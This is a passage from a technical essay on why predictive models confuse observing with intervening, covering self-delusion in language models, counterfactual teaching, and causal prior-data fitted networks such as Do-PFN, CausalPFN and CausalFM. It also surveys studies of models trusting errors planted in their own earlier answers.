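Later theory attributes part of the problem to the choice of goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a 2022 proof that conditioning on returns finds the best policy only under strong assumptions, including that chance plays almost no part. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that the reliance on luck comes from a mismatch between what counts as success and what the user cares about. When the two match, conditioning on success is a cautious improvement on the recorded play. The gambling game fits this account. The recorded players earned 1 half the time and the conditioned model earns it five times in six, so the model is better if only the chance of earning 1 matters. It does badly only because "earned 1" ignores the size of the losses.

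The same thing can happen with an ordinary prompt. A user who asks for the diary of an investor who tripled their money in a year is conditioning on an outcome that reckless bets produce more often than careful ones. The diary may be an accurate prediction of what such an investor would write and still be bad advice.

Conditioning on success can also make a model too cautious. Douglas and colleagues describe a game of three rounds in which the player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time regardless of the later picks, and anything else loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the games they open with a diamond and half of those they open with a heart. A model trained on these players and conditioned on winning therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time. It would play perfectly after a diamond,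 but it predicts its later moves from players who were worse than it is. Douglas and colleagues call this problem predictor-policy incoherence.

Retraining the model on its own winning games helps here. The model always wins after a diamond and wins half the time after a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. The chance of opening with one goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to the best policy in any game with a finite number of situations, moves and rounds, provided the original players tried every move at least some of the time.

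### Do language models still do this?

Chat software marks which turns belong to the user and which to the model, so the context contains the information needed to tell them apart. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how models use this information by putting the same mistake, sometimes as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy when the mistake is in the model's answer instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models without special training in reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

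Models find their own mistakes harder to reject than a user's. If a model treated its own words as imposed, they would carry no weight as evidence, and it should reject its own mistakes at least as easily. Tsui traces the difference to the examples that developers use to train assistants, most of which contain no words of self-correction such as "wait" or "but". In such data, an assistant's statements nearly always stand, which gives a predictor reason to treat them as true. But a model might also register the mistake and predict that assistants don't take things back. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of the blind spot, so the models still had the knowledge they needed. However, "Wait" is itself evidence of a mistake, because writers tend to use it when they have noticed an error.

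Tsui planted these mistakes. When Tsui instead took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors. That is a lower bound on the share they could have caught, and it suggests that planted mistakes exaggerate the problem.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent gap between the two sources. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 56 controversial claims. The models reversed their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when it appeared as the user's. On problems about shapes, though, a wrong answer lowered accuracy about equally, by 37% when it appeared as the model's own and by 39% when it appeared as the user's.

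Repetition strengthens the effect, as it does with the slot machines. When seven small open models took a multiple-choice science test with ten copies of a wrong answer in their own earlier turns, between 75% and 99% of their mistakes repeated that answer, compared with about a third expected by chance. The models may treat each copy as new evidence. Or they may be predicting that a statement repeated ten times in a text will probably appear again, which is a sound prediction whether or not the statement is correct.

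The closest modern parallel to the bandit is an experiment in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025). Google's Gemma2 models received a written history of random button presses and rewards, with one button repeated up to a hundred times, and had to choose the next press. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of the rewards it had given. The largest did so only 14% of the time, but it tended to stay with the best button it had tried instead of trying others.

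#### Evidence about the world or about the author

Self-delusion in its original form needs a hidden fact about the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a task with no hidden fact. Models were given a list of words, each with a number, and kept a running total as the user named words one by one. The researchers altered the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though a step counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. The effect persisted in open models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

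The context contained everything the task required, so by the argument about the menu photograph the delusion should have vanished. But the hidden variable may have been the competence of the author producing the answers, which the context didn't settle. A history full of errors is evidence of a careless author, and a model that predicts such an author well will make careless mistakes. Sinha and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, that the models continue their context in the most likely way.

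Some of the effect can't come from the model taking the earlier text as true. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before solving it. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%, and it still fell substantially when the models were told that the solution was wrong. In an arithmetic puzzle, the new attempts were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made from scratch. A Bayesian who learned that a solution was wrong would move away from it, so this looks more like copying than inference. The strongest models were little affected. On one set of competition problems, with one wrong solution in the prompt, GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%, while the small open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 51.9% to 17.5%.

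Most of those solutions came from other models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested a model's own reasoning by adding one sentence to it while the agent was choosing a move on a grid. The sentence falsely claimed that the agent had looked at the grid again and that a different move was correct. The paper reports that this switched the preferred move in every case where the agent had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was 0.95 or more. The agent treated a sentence in its own reasoning as a record of an observation. This is almost the original form of self-delusion, except that the researchers wrote the sentence.

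### Learning from the results of its own choices

In principle, training a model on the results of its own choices should remove the delusion. If the model from the first example plays 1,000 games, picking boxes at random, about 500 end with a frog. A model trained on records of these games gives the prize a probability of 0.5 after either choice. It still conditions on the choice in the ordinary way, but the prize's location did not influence the choices in the new data, so observing a choice and imposing it now lead to the same prediction, as in a randomised trial.

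Douglas and colleagues tested this with a small transformer and a simulated padlock with fifteen switches. Ten digits of the code were always the same, and the other five changed randomly from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the lock always opened once they had set the last five switches. The model learned to expect the lock to open after its own guesses too. The gap between its predictions and the true chance of the lock opening was 1.39, on a measure where 0 means no gap. The gap fell to 0.18 after further training on the model's own games, with the failures marked as failures. Its success rate in opening the lock barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because practice could not reveal the random digits.

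The method depends on real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text is just added to the training data, learning from it will only confirm the model's delusions. They propose a different kind of training, in which an expert responds to each of the model's actions by showing what the right action would have been.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts supplies outcomes, and the results with language models are encouraging but uneven. When Schmied and colleagues rewarded models for their payouts, the share of choices going to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35% if the history contained up to ten repetitions, but stayed high if it contained many. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which their developers had trained by reinforcement learning, kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. They give two possible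 reasons. The training may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards succeeding at the task, or the models may have benefited from software that deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so that they work out each answer afresh. Deleting the history also helped models that did not think first, which gives the second reason some support.

Tsui likewise found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, but reinforcement learning may not be essential to achieve this. Ordinary training on 5,306 examples of written reasoning, many of which included corrections, reduced one model's blind spot by 76%. The important factor may be training data that contain mistakes followed by their correction, no matter who made the mistakes.

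Experiments by Nam and colleagues support this. Standard reinforcement learning on questions with known answers did little to stop wrong answers earlier in the conversation from misleading small models. When the researchers also planted wrong answers in the training conversations, accuracy after errors falsely attributed to the model was 43% higher than with the standard method. The improvement did not reliably extend to errors the model had made itself. Nam and colleagues point out that these cases often involve a second difficulty, because a model that got a problem wrong unaided may not be able to solve it at all.

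## Can a predictor be trained to treat part of its input as an intervention?

Training scores a predictor on the probability it gave to the right answer, so the predictor does best when its probabilities match how often each answer occurs in its training examples. This is true whether somebody observed or imposed the condition in an example. A predictor can therefore learn interventional probabilities if its training examples contain interventions and its input shows which parts somebody imposed. The right answers are hard to get because someone has to carry out each intervention and record what follows. Researchers have taken such answers from experts, from text that labels interventions, and from simulated worlds.

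### An expert who corrects the model

Ortega and colleagues designed a training method to prevent self-delusion. It needs a collection of tasks, an expert who knows the hidden facts of each task, and a model that doesn't know them. Each turn has four steps.

1. The model gives probabilities for the expert's next action.
2. It samples an action of its own from those probabilities. This action goes into the record, and the task responds to it.
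3. The expert, who has seen the same record, reveals the action they would have taken.
4. The trainer scores the model on the probability it gave to the expert's action, then discards that action.

Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the score depends on an action that was never taken in the game. The model also predicts the task's responses, and the trainer scores those predictions against the actual responses, which is factual teaching.

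The five slot machines from the previous section show why this works. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each other arm 25%. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Suppose a game opens with a pull of arm 3 that wins nothing. How likely is the expert to choose arm 3 next?

In 5,000 games that the expert plays alone, arm 3 is the best arm in 1,000, and the expert opens with it in 600 of those. The expert also opens with it in 400 of the other 4,000 games. The opening pull loses in 150 of the 600 games where arm 3 is best and in 300 of the 400 where it isn't. In these 450 games, the expert picks arm 3 again 0.6 × 150 + 0.1 × 300 = 120 times, or about 27% of the time.

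Now suppose the model makes the first pull. The model has no information about which arm is best, so it opens with arm 3 equally often whichever arm is best. Among 1,000 games that open with arm 3, it is the best arm in 200 and loses in 50 of those. It is a poor arm in the other 800 and loses in 600 of those. Of the 650 games in which arm 3 loses, the expert would pick it again in 0.6 × 50 + 0.1 × 600 = 90, or 14%.

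A network trained on the first set of games learns P(arm 3 next | arm 3, loss) = 0.27, while the same network trained by the same rule on the second set learns P(arm 3 next | do(arm 3), loss) = 0.14. It needs no causal theory, because the model's own picks removed the confounding from the training games. In general, the model chooses actions using only the record, so its choices carry no further information about the hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues prove that training therefore leads to the right predictions for imposed choices if the network is flexible enough to represent them.

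The method resembles an older one called DAgger, in which an expert also labels situations that a learner's own actions have led to. DAgger is meant to cover situations that seldom arise when the expert acts, so it matters less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Better prediction does not remove confounding, however. The 27% figure is exactly right for the expert's own games but still wrong for games that the model opens.

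#### Two versions of every symbol

A pull by the expert and the same pull by the model have different implications, so Ortega and colleagues recommend treating x and do(x) as different symbols. Three binary inputs have 2³ = 8 possible pasts. If somebody can also impose each input, it has four possible values (0, 1, do(0) and do(1)), and there are 4³ = 64 pasts. The right prediction after one past does not determine the right prediction after another. In a conversation, nobody knows in advance whether the user or the model will write a given word, so a language model would have to learn both versions of every word.

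A large network would presumably apply much of what it learned from one version to the other, but its training would still need enough examples of each to show how they differ. Speaker labels, like those in chat software, let the network identify which version it is reading, but they don't specify what it should infer from that version.

Counterfactual teaching also covers only the model's own actions. The network still treats everything else in the record as observed, and doesn't learn what would follow if someone had imposed it. The method could stop a fast-food assistant from treating its own guess about the menu as evidence, but it would not let a user impose the loss of the world's chip factories as an intervention.

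#### Why recordings are not enough

Most training data are recordings, so the trainer cannot question the expert. Suppose a recorded expert chose arm 1 first and the model picks arm 3. The trainer can score the model's first prediction against arm 1, but the recording does not show what reward arm 3 would have given or what the expert would have done next.

Switching to recordings that do open with arm 3 leads back to the figure of 27%, since the experts in those games often chose arm 3 because it was the best arm. More data would not help, because even if every possible game appeared thousands of times, arm 3 would still be the best arm disproportionately often in the games that open with it.

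To correct for this, the trainer needs to know which arm was best in each game, or at least have a hypothesis about what the expert knew. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

Web text is a recording of this kind, since it seldom includes everything its authors knew. People who correct an assistant's own drafts are closer to the live expert, as long as they know something the assistant doesn't. Someone who has never seen the menu, for example, can't teach the assistant how far to trust its guess.

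### Text that labels interventions

Another option is to mark in the training text which values were observed and which were set by intervention. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) tried this in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, using a transformer and a small invented language.

The language describes causal models with four variables, V1 to V4. Each variable equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the earlier variables, plus a little noise. A model's four constants and six weights can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 causal models. Each model has a four-letter name.

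The training text contained two kinds of string. A DATA string names a causal model, lists up to two interventions, each marked DO, and gives the values the variables then took. An INFERENCE string is a worked counterfactual. It names a model, lists one or two observations marked OBS and up to two interventions marked DO, and gives the exact mean and standard deviation each variable would have had. In one such string, V2 was −0.3 but would have been 0.7 if V1 had been set to −2.0.

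For 1,000 of the causal models, the training text included DATA strings but no INFERENCE strings. The network could learn what happened in these models after interventions, but its training text contained no worked counterfactuals about them. The test was whether it could still answer counterfactual questions about these models.

| Causal models | Average error of the network | Average error when always giving the mean answer |
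|---|---|---|
| DATA and INFERENCE strings in training | 0.017 | 2.340 |
| DATA strings only | 0.016 | 2.237 |

Numbers in the text have one decimal place, so with an average error of 0.016, most of the answers must have been exactly right. The network can't have memorised answers about the 1,000 models, because its training text contained none. It must have learned a method from the other models and applied it to the information about these 1,000 in the DATA strings.

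#### Editing the causal model inside the network

Butkus and Kriegeskorte then looked for the causal models inside the network by fitting linear decoders to read each constant or weight from the network's activity just after it had processed a model's name. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The decoders recovered the constant for V1 almost perfectly from the sixth of the twelve layers on. For the other nine numbers, accuracy in the best layer ranged from 50% to 77%.

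They also edited the network's activity, which they illustrate with one question. They adjusted the third layer until the decoder gave the weight from V1 to V2 as 1 instead of 0, and the network's answers changed to those that the altered causal model implies. This suggests that the network uses the representation to work out its answers. However, one example doesn't show how often such edits succeed, and the decoder for that weight was right only about 40% of the time in the third layer.

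#### What the training text already contained

The network learned only by predicting text, but the text described interventions. Butkus and Kriegeskorte emphasise that a learner can receive data passively even when the data come from experiments, as a student does when reading a laboratory report. Their result counts against Pearl's claim that networks trained by prediction can't get beyond association. It does not show that associations alone are enough to answer causal questions, because the DATA strings came from the second level of Pearl's ladder and the INFERENCE strings from the third.

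The task was also easier than most causal problems because arrows always ran from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, and no two variables shared a hidden cause. A learner that knows this order can determine the weights from ordinary observations alone.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte suggest that language models could learn about causes in the same way, because ordinary writing is full of interventions. Their example is *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks, then eats a cake and grows. But the values after DO in their strings were random numbers, unrelated to the background noise, whereas people usually act for reasons. "The doctor prescribed tablets" describes an intervention, yet what usually follows that sentence is still confounded, as it was for the blood-pressure tablets. DO got its meaning from the way a computer generated the strings,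 and no ordinary verb guarantees that an action was chosen independently of other influences on the outcome.

### Practice on simulated worlds

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network can answer questions only about causal models named in its training text. A prior-data fitted network, or PFN, takes a whole table of new data as input, much as a language model takes a prompt. TabPFN, a widely used example, was trained on millions of synthetic tables to predict a missing outcome in a new row. Because a computer generates the tables, it can also carry out any intervention and record the result.

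In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used this to train a 7.3-million-parameter network to predict the effects of interventions. Training repeats the following steps for millions of simulated worlds.

1. Draw a random causal model, with its own graph, equations and noise.
2. Run it undisturbed and collect a table of observations.
3. Create new individuals, set each one's treatment to 0 or 1 regardless of its usual causes, and run the model on to get their outcomes.
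4. Show the network the table, the individuals' characteristics before treatment, and the treatments. Score it on the probabilities it gave to the outcomes.

The network never receives the causal graph. A special signal marks the treatment column, and the treatment is always set by intervention in the rows the network must predict. A value's position in the input therefore identifies it as an intervention, as a DO label would.

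Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six kinds of causal graph, with 100 simulated tables for each. The most informative baseline was Dont-PFN, a network trained on the same simulated worlds to predict outcomes without an intervention, so it learned to condition instead of to intervene. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better than Dont-PFN. On a further graph, where the treatment was independent of the individuals' characteristics, ordinary regression did about as well as Do-PFN, as expected when observing a treatment and setting it lead to the same prediction. Do-PFN also roughly matched methods that were given the true graph.

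Do-PFN also did well in two tests on real data, one on smartphone sales at Amazon and the other on law-school admissions. But nobody had run the experiments that would give the correct answers, so the researchers compared its predictions with answers from models they had fitted to an accepted causal graph.

### When different worlds fit the same table

A PFN's answer is an average over simulated worlds, weighted by how probable the table makes each of them. Writing m for a world,

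P(y | do(x), table) = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) × P(m | table).

The network's prediction can be wrong in the barometer example because the records fit both a world in which air pressure drives the needle and the weather and a world in which the needle causes storms. Pushing the needle down gives a 0.30 chance of a storm in the pressure world and 0.79 in the needle world. A perfectly trained network outputs 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.79 ≈ 0.55 if the simulator produces both worlds equally often, but 0.35 if only one in ten is a needle world.

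A longer table does not change either answer, because whoever wrote the simulator fixed each answer by choosing how often to generate each kind of world. An effect is identifiable under a set of assumptions if it is the same in every world that satisfies the assumptions and fits the observations. The effect of pushing the needle is not identifiable here.

Robertson and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that training brings Do-PFN as close as possible to the true interventional probabilities on average over the simulated worlds, but stress that this does not mean it can estimate every effect. When a hidden confounder made the effect unidentifiable, Do-PFN gave appropriately wide ranges of outcomes, as a Bayesian method should. However, the test worlds came from much the same simulator as the training worlds. Whether the ranges would be right for real data depends on how well the simulator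 matches reality.

#### Ruling out the awkward worlds

Other researchers restrict the simulator so that the problem can't arise. In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) trained a network only on worlds with no hidden confounding, where the chance of treatment depends entirely on recorded characteristics. They prove that the network's ideal estimates converge on the true effects as the table grows if and only if the effects are identifiable across the simulated worlds. A large enough table narrows the possibilities to the worlds that produce such data but can't distinguish between those worlds, so the estimate is reliable only if the effect is the same in all of them.

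On 310 standard benchmark tasks, CausalPFN had the best average rank for estimating how effects vary between individuals. It was not adjusted to each task, while the competing methods needed tuning. But these tasks mostly fit its assumption, and a user with a new table has to decide whether the assumption holds.

*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach with CausalFM, which trains separate networks for different causal settings. The back-door setting has no hidden confounding. Another setting uses an instrument, a variable such as a lottery that affects who gets treated but influences the outcome only through the treatment. The front-door setting has a hidden confounder, but the treatment affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate step.

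Ma and colleagues criticise Do-PFN because its estimates may never settle on the true effect, however much data it receives. They prove that a simulator can't guarantee correct estimates in the long run if it includes worlds that fit the data but violate the identifying assumptions, unless the errors from those worlds happen to cancel. In their tests, CausalFM had an error of 0.847 in the front-door setting, compared with 1.274 for Do-PFN and 0.889 for the best conventional method. The networks were much closer in the back-door setting, with errors of 0.515 for CausalFM, 0.557 for CausalPFN and 0.586 for Do-PFN, and the results varied by about 0.2 either way.

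| Network | Simulated worlds in training | What the user has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Many kinds of graph, including some with hidden confounders | That the mix of simulated worlds is realistic |
| CausalPFN | Treatment depends only on recorded characteristics | That there is no hidden confounding |
| CausalFM | A separate collection for each causal setting | That the chosen setting applies |

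The criticism of Do-PFN is correct, but CausalFM's definite answer relies on information from the user, who has to say which setting applies. If the user is wrong, CausalFM will give a definite but wrong answer, where Do-PFN might have given a wide range. CausalFM is the better choice for somebody who knows that a lottery assigned the treatment, but the wide range is more useful to somebody who doesn't know how the data arose.

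### Simulators that expect little confounding

Even when the effect is identifiable, the choice of simulated worlds can distort the answer. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, call this prior-induced confounding bias. They measured how much confounding the simulators produce using

Δ = (true average effect) − (average outcome of the treated − average outcome of the untreated).

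For example, suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points, but doctors give it to the sickest patients, so the recovery rate is 10 points lower among treated patients than untreated ones. Then Δ is 5 − (−10) = 15 points. If Δ is zero, comparing the two groups directly gives the drug's average effect, and on average observing the treatment is no different from imposing it.

Melnychuk and colleagues generated 512 tables of 10,000 rows from each simulator, and found that Δ clustered closely around zero for TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM. The usual explanation for this kind of bias is that random equations for the treatment and the outcome seldom depend on the same characteristics. A network trained on such data has a prior that observing a treatment and imposing it give nearly the same result, which is the assumption that causal training is supposed to remove. In the drug example,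 the network would tend to underestimate the confounding, which would move its estimate towards the misleading figure of −10.

The bias can persist however large the table becomes, or shrink too slowly for the network's stated uncertainty to be accurate. Melnychuk and colleagues say the exact size of the bias can't be worked out for networks this complicated. They accept that CausalPFN and CausalFM may already partly correct for it, because their training worlds included treatments and effects. One of those colleagues, Balazadeh, helped to develop CausalPFN.

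Their remedy leaves the network unchanged and corrects its estimate of the treatment effect afterwards. Let π(x) be the probability that a person with characteristics x receives the treatment. The correction takes each person's error, which is the actual outcome minus the predicted one, and multiplies it by 1/π(x) if the person was treated and by −1/(1 − π(x)) if not. It then adds the average of these weighted errors to the estimated effect. If doctors treat only one in ten patients of some type, the errors for the treated ones count ten times. The correction therefore uses information about how people came to be treated, which a prediction of outcomes can leave out.

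With TabPFN, the correction gave well-calibrated uncertainty about average effects in most of the tests. But one of the errors the correction should make negligible began to grow again in tables of more than 5,000 rows, because TabPFN estimated π(x) poorly where it was close to 0 or 1. The correction also assumes the table records every confounder, so it can't distinguish pressure worlds from needle worlds.

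### Learning both outcomes together

In a simulated world, the trainer can generate the same patient's outcomes with and without treatment, but each training example for Do-PFN and CausalPFN shows only one of them. Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, train networks to predict both outcomes for each individual at once, with the same background noise in both.

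This matters for questions about particular individuals. If the two outcomes have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the individual effect is

σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀.

If both standard deviations are 1, the variance is 2 when the outcomes are independent and 0.2 when ρ is 0.9. Earlier networks predicted the outcomes separately, which amounts to setting ρ to 0. Real data never show the value of ρ, even in a randomised trial.

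Danisman and colleagues retrained three networks in this way: Do-PFN, a version of CausalPFN, and UWYK ("Use What You Know"), which resembles Do-PFN but accepts partial knowledge of the causal graph. On five semi-synthetic datasets, the typical relative error in Do-PFN's estimates of the average effect fell from 0.89 to 0.31. UWYK's error fell from 0.76 to 0.48 when it was given no knowledge of the graph. CausalPFN did not improve overall, and on one of the datasets its error in estimating individual effects rose from 0.82 to 1.20.

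On simulated worlds where the two outcomes were strongly related, a score for the ranges that Do-PFN and UWYK predicted for individual effects improved by 55 to 77%. In another test, the networks predicted one real twin's outcome from the other's. Joint training reduced the squared error by 22 to 48% compared with versions that relied on a guessed correlation.

These are substantial gains, but they do not make ρ identifiable. The trained network infers ρ from the simulated worlds that fit the table, so its estimate still depends on the simulator. In one set of test worlds, each individual's outcomes under different treatments were almost perfectly correlated, which gives an advantage to a network whose training biases it towards a strong relationship. The twin data are more persuasive because the outcomes are real, although a twin only stands in for the same person under another treatment.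 Danisman and colleagues acknowledge that two equally capable networks can favour different causal models when both models fit the data.

### How do the networks compare with an ordinary predictor?

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tests these networks against a simpler arrangement, which combines explicit causal formulas such as back-door adjustment with a recent version of TabPFN that makes only observational predictions. TabPFN estimates the ordinary conditional probabilities, and the formula combines them into a causal effect.

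They generated 40 simulated worlds and tested the methods on four versions of each. The versions had the same true effect and differed only in whether the table included the confounder, an intermediate step, an instrument, or imperfect measurements of the confounder. TabPFN with a formula had the lowest error in three of the four cases, and CausalFM had the lowest when the table included an instrument.

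Jung and colleagues also altered the worlds to see whether the estimates responded correctly. When they reversed the direction of the confounding but left the effect unchanged, CausalPFN's estimates changed considerably. When they doubled the effect, Do-PFN's estimates changed too little. CausalFM's estimates had both problems to varying degrees. A network that had learned to separate confounding from effects should have passed both tests.

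A further test used three real randomised trials, with outcomes recorded before anyone received the treatment. One trial offered some unemployed people a bonus for finding work, and the test compared their earnings before the offer with those of people who weren't offered it. The bonus can't have affected earlier earnings, so the true effect is zero. On this trial, CausalFM had a mean squared error of 0.0016 and Do-PFN 0.125. TabPFN with a simple formula did best on the other two.

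The comparison is a little unfair to the causal networks. CausalPFN and Do-PFN had not learned how to use instruments or imperfect measurements, and received them as ordinary columns. The version of TabPFN was also about a year newer than either, so some of its advantage may come from being a better network in general. Even so, the results suggest that a predictor doesn't have to learn about interventions if the user knows the right formula and has the data it requires.

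### From tables to text

Training a language model in the same way would require simulated worlds that produce documents. These worlds would need events with causes, people who learn about the events, and reasons for those people to write. The trainer could then remove the chip factories from a simulated world, let events continue, and score the model on how well it predicts the documents that follow. A label in the prompt would mark the removal as an intervention. It would also have to specify whether the trainer had changed the event, a report of it, or only the words on the page.

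Such training could probably teach a model what the label means, but applying the label to the real world is harder. The results for the 1,000 causal models without worked counterfactuals are somewhat encouraging, because the network learned a method from other causal models and combined it with facts about these. A model might likewise learn the method from simulated worlds and the facts about our world from ordinary text. But the DATA strings for those 1,000 models included random interventions on their variables. Chip factories have never been removed at random, and the few major shortages on record all had causes of their own.

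Some text reports the effects of real interventions, such as the published results of randomised trials. Companies run similar experiments on their websites, and governments sometimes allocate places in schools or training schemes by lottery. A trainer could label the treatments in such reports as imposed, score a model on how well it predicts the results, and hold out later experiments for testing. The training signal would then come from real experiments rather than a simulator.

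However, these experiments involve changes that somebody can make to many people or classrooms independently. They provide little evidence about changes that happen once and affect everyone, such as a worldwide pause in AI research. A model trained on them might predict the results of new drug trials well without having learned anything reliable about the effects of a pause.

The choice of simulator would also matter more than it does for tables. Suppose governments that lose their chip factories usually start a war in one simulator and usually negotiate in another. Both simulators could be consistent with the historical record, since no government has faced that situation. Two language models, one trained on each simulator, could then predict existing text equally well but make opposite predictions about what would follow if somebody removed the factories. Researchers can hope to settle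 such a disagreement about a medical table with a trial, but no trial is possible for the factories, so users would have to judge the simulators' assumptions for themselves.

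## Can a question be set up so that conditioning gives the causal answer?

Training a predictor on interventions takes experiments or simulators, so a user might prefer to change the question instead. Pushing a barometer's needle is itself an event that people can learn about and condition on. Someone who hears that a prankster pushed the needle down still gives a storm a probability of 0.30, by ordinary conditioning on both the low needle and how it came to be low.

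### Conditioning on the push

To write this down, add a variable F to the barometer's causal graph, with a single arrow from F to the needle. F is "idle" when the needle follows the air pressure as usual, and "low" when somebody has pushed the needle down. Then

P(needle low | pressure, F = idle) = 0.9 if the pressure has fallen and 0.1 if it has not,

P(needle low | pressure, F = low) = 1 in either case.

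Since F carries no information about the pressure,

P(storm | F = low) = P(storm) = 0.30 = P(storm | do(low)).

How often people push needles doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only the days when somebody does. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) describes this method, which Pearl had used two years earlier, as equivalent to changing the model itself.

*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) uses a similar variable but gives it no probability. The variable only labels the regime, meaning the circumstances in which the other probabilities hold. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, argues that graphs with such labels are the cleanest way to represent causes. The 2014 paper also makes explicit that the background causes must have the same distribution in every regime. This assumption fails if, for example, a harbourmaster pushes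 the needle down to warn fishing crews whenever dark clouds appear. The push is then good evidence of a storm, so conditioning on F no longer gives the causal effect of moving the needle.

Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, turns the idea into a general thesis. Learning that X = x is true and learning that X = x "has been made true" are different pieces of information, and conditioning on the second gives the interventional distribution. If u stands for the values of all the background variables, the formula is

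P(Y | X made x) = Σ_u P(Y | X = x, u) × P(u).

The background keeps its original weights, as in back-door adjustment. But the background normally determines X, so if the pressure is steady and the barometer is working, "needle low" contradicts the background and the conditional probability is undefined. In a companion paper, *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, Huber avoids this by giving some probability to worlds where the usual equations fail. "The needle was made low" then picks out the worlds where every equation except the needle's holds.

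An act's value depends on its effects in causal decision theory and on what the act is evidence for in evidential decision theory. Huber argues that one version of causal decision theory becomes a kind of evidential decision theory if people condition on everything they know, including that they brought the act about themselves.

The mathematics, which Huber calls "entirely trivial", doesn't remove the need for causal knowledge. The companion paper shows that without causal assumptions, there is no difference between being true and being made true. In a world where needles cause storms, conditioning on F = low would give 0.79, so we can't use the new variable to find out which world we live in.

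A predictor of text faces a further problem. F has no causes and affects only the needle, but a sentence reporting that somebody pushed the needle has an author, and the person who pushed it had reasons. The user therefore needs a condition that can appear in text and behaves enough like F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causal Models* gives a rule for when an observation can replace an action. If nothing connects X with Y after the arrows out of X are deleted and the other stated facts are held fixed, seeing X and setting X give the same answer.

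### Supplying the background

Suppose a user wants to know whether closing a town's only bus line would lead to a wave of shop closures. In this invented example, one town in five has a budget crisis. Towns in crisis close their bus line 40% of the time, and towns with sound finances 5% of the time. The chance of a wave of shop closures is as follows.

| Town's finances | Bus line open | Bus line closed |
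|---|---|---|
| Budget crisis | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Among 1,000 towns, 80 in crisis and 40 with sound finances close their lines. If a prompt reports a closure, the probability of a crisis is therefore 80/120 ≈ 0.67, and the chance of shop closures is about 0.67 × 0.6 + 0.33 × 0.2 ≈ 0.47. If somebody imposed the closure regardless of the town's finances, the probability of a crisis would remain 0.2, and the chance of shop closures would be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28.

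The user can keep the model from inferring the town's finances by stating them in the prompt. The answer is then 0.20 for a town with sound finances and 0.60 for a town in crisis, and each is the right causal answer for that kind of town. To get the average for all towns, the user can weight the two answers by 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.28.

The prompt can omit the confounder if it includes something else that blocks the path. Pearl gives the example of farmers who treat their soil against eelworms, small pests that damage oats. They choose which plots to treat based on last year's eelworm population, which nobody recorded and which also affects this year's harvest. Soil samples from before and after the treatment and at the end of the season are enough to work out the treatment's effect on the harvest. Likewise, if councils decide about bus lines by looking only at the town's published credit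 rating, a prompt that states the rating is enough. But Pearl's result depends on which arrows are missing from the graph. If another hidden factor affected both the final eelworm count and the harvest, the same samples would no longer be enough.

In a prompt, the statement about finances is also only a report. Suppose such statements are wrong 5% of the time. Of every 1,000 towns, 42 would be described as sound and close their bus lines, and 4 of those 42 would actually be in crisis. Towns with sound finances are less likely to close their lines, so a closure casts some doubt on the description. The chance of a hidden crisis is about 10%, and the predictor's answer rises from 0.20 to 0.24.

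As with the chip factories, users can only rule out causes they have thought of, and ruling out one makes the others more likely. In the prompt about Evan Hubinger leaving the Bay Area, suppose the probability that he leaves because of an earthquake is 0.001, for ordinary reasons also 0.001, and because of some other dramatic event 0.0002. Ruling out the earthquake raises the probability of the other event, given that he left, from 9% to 17%.

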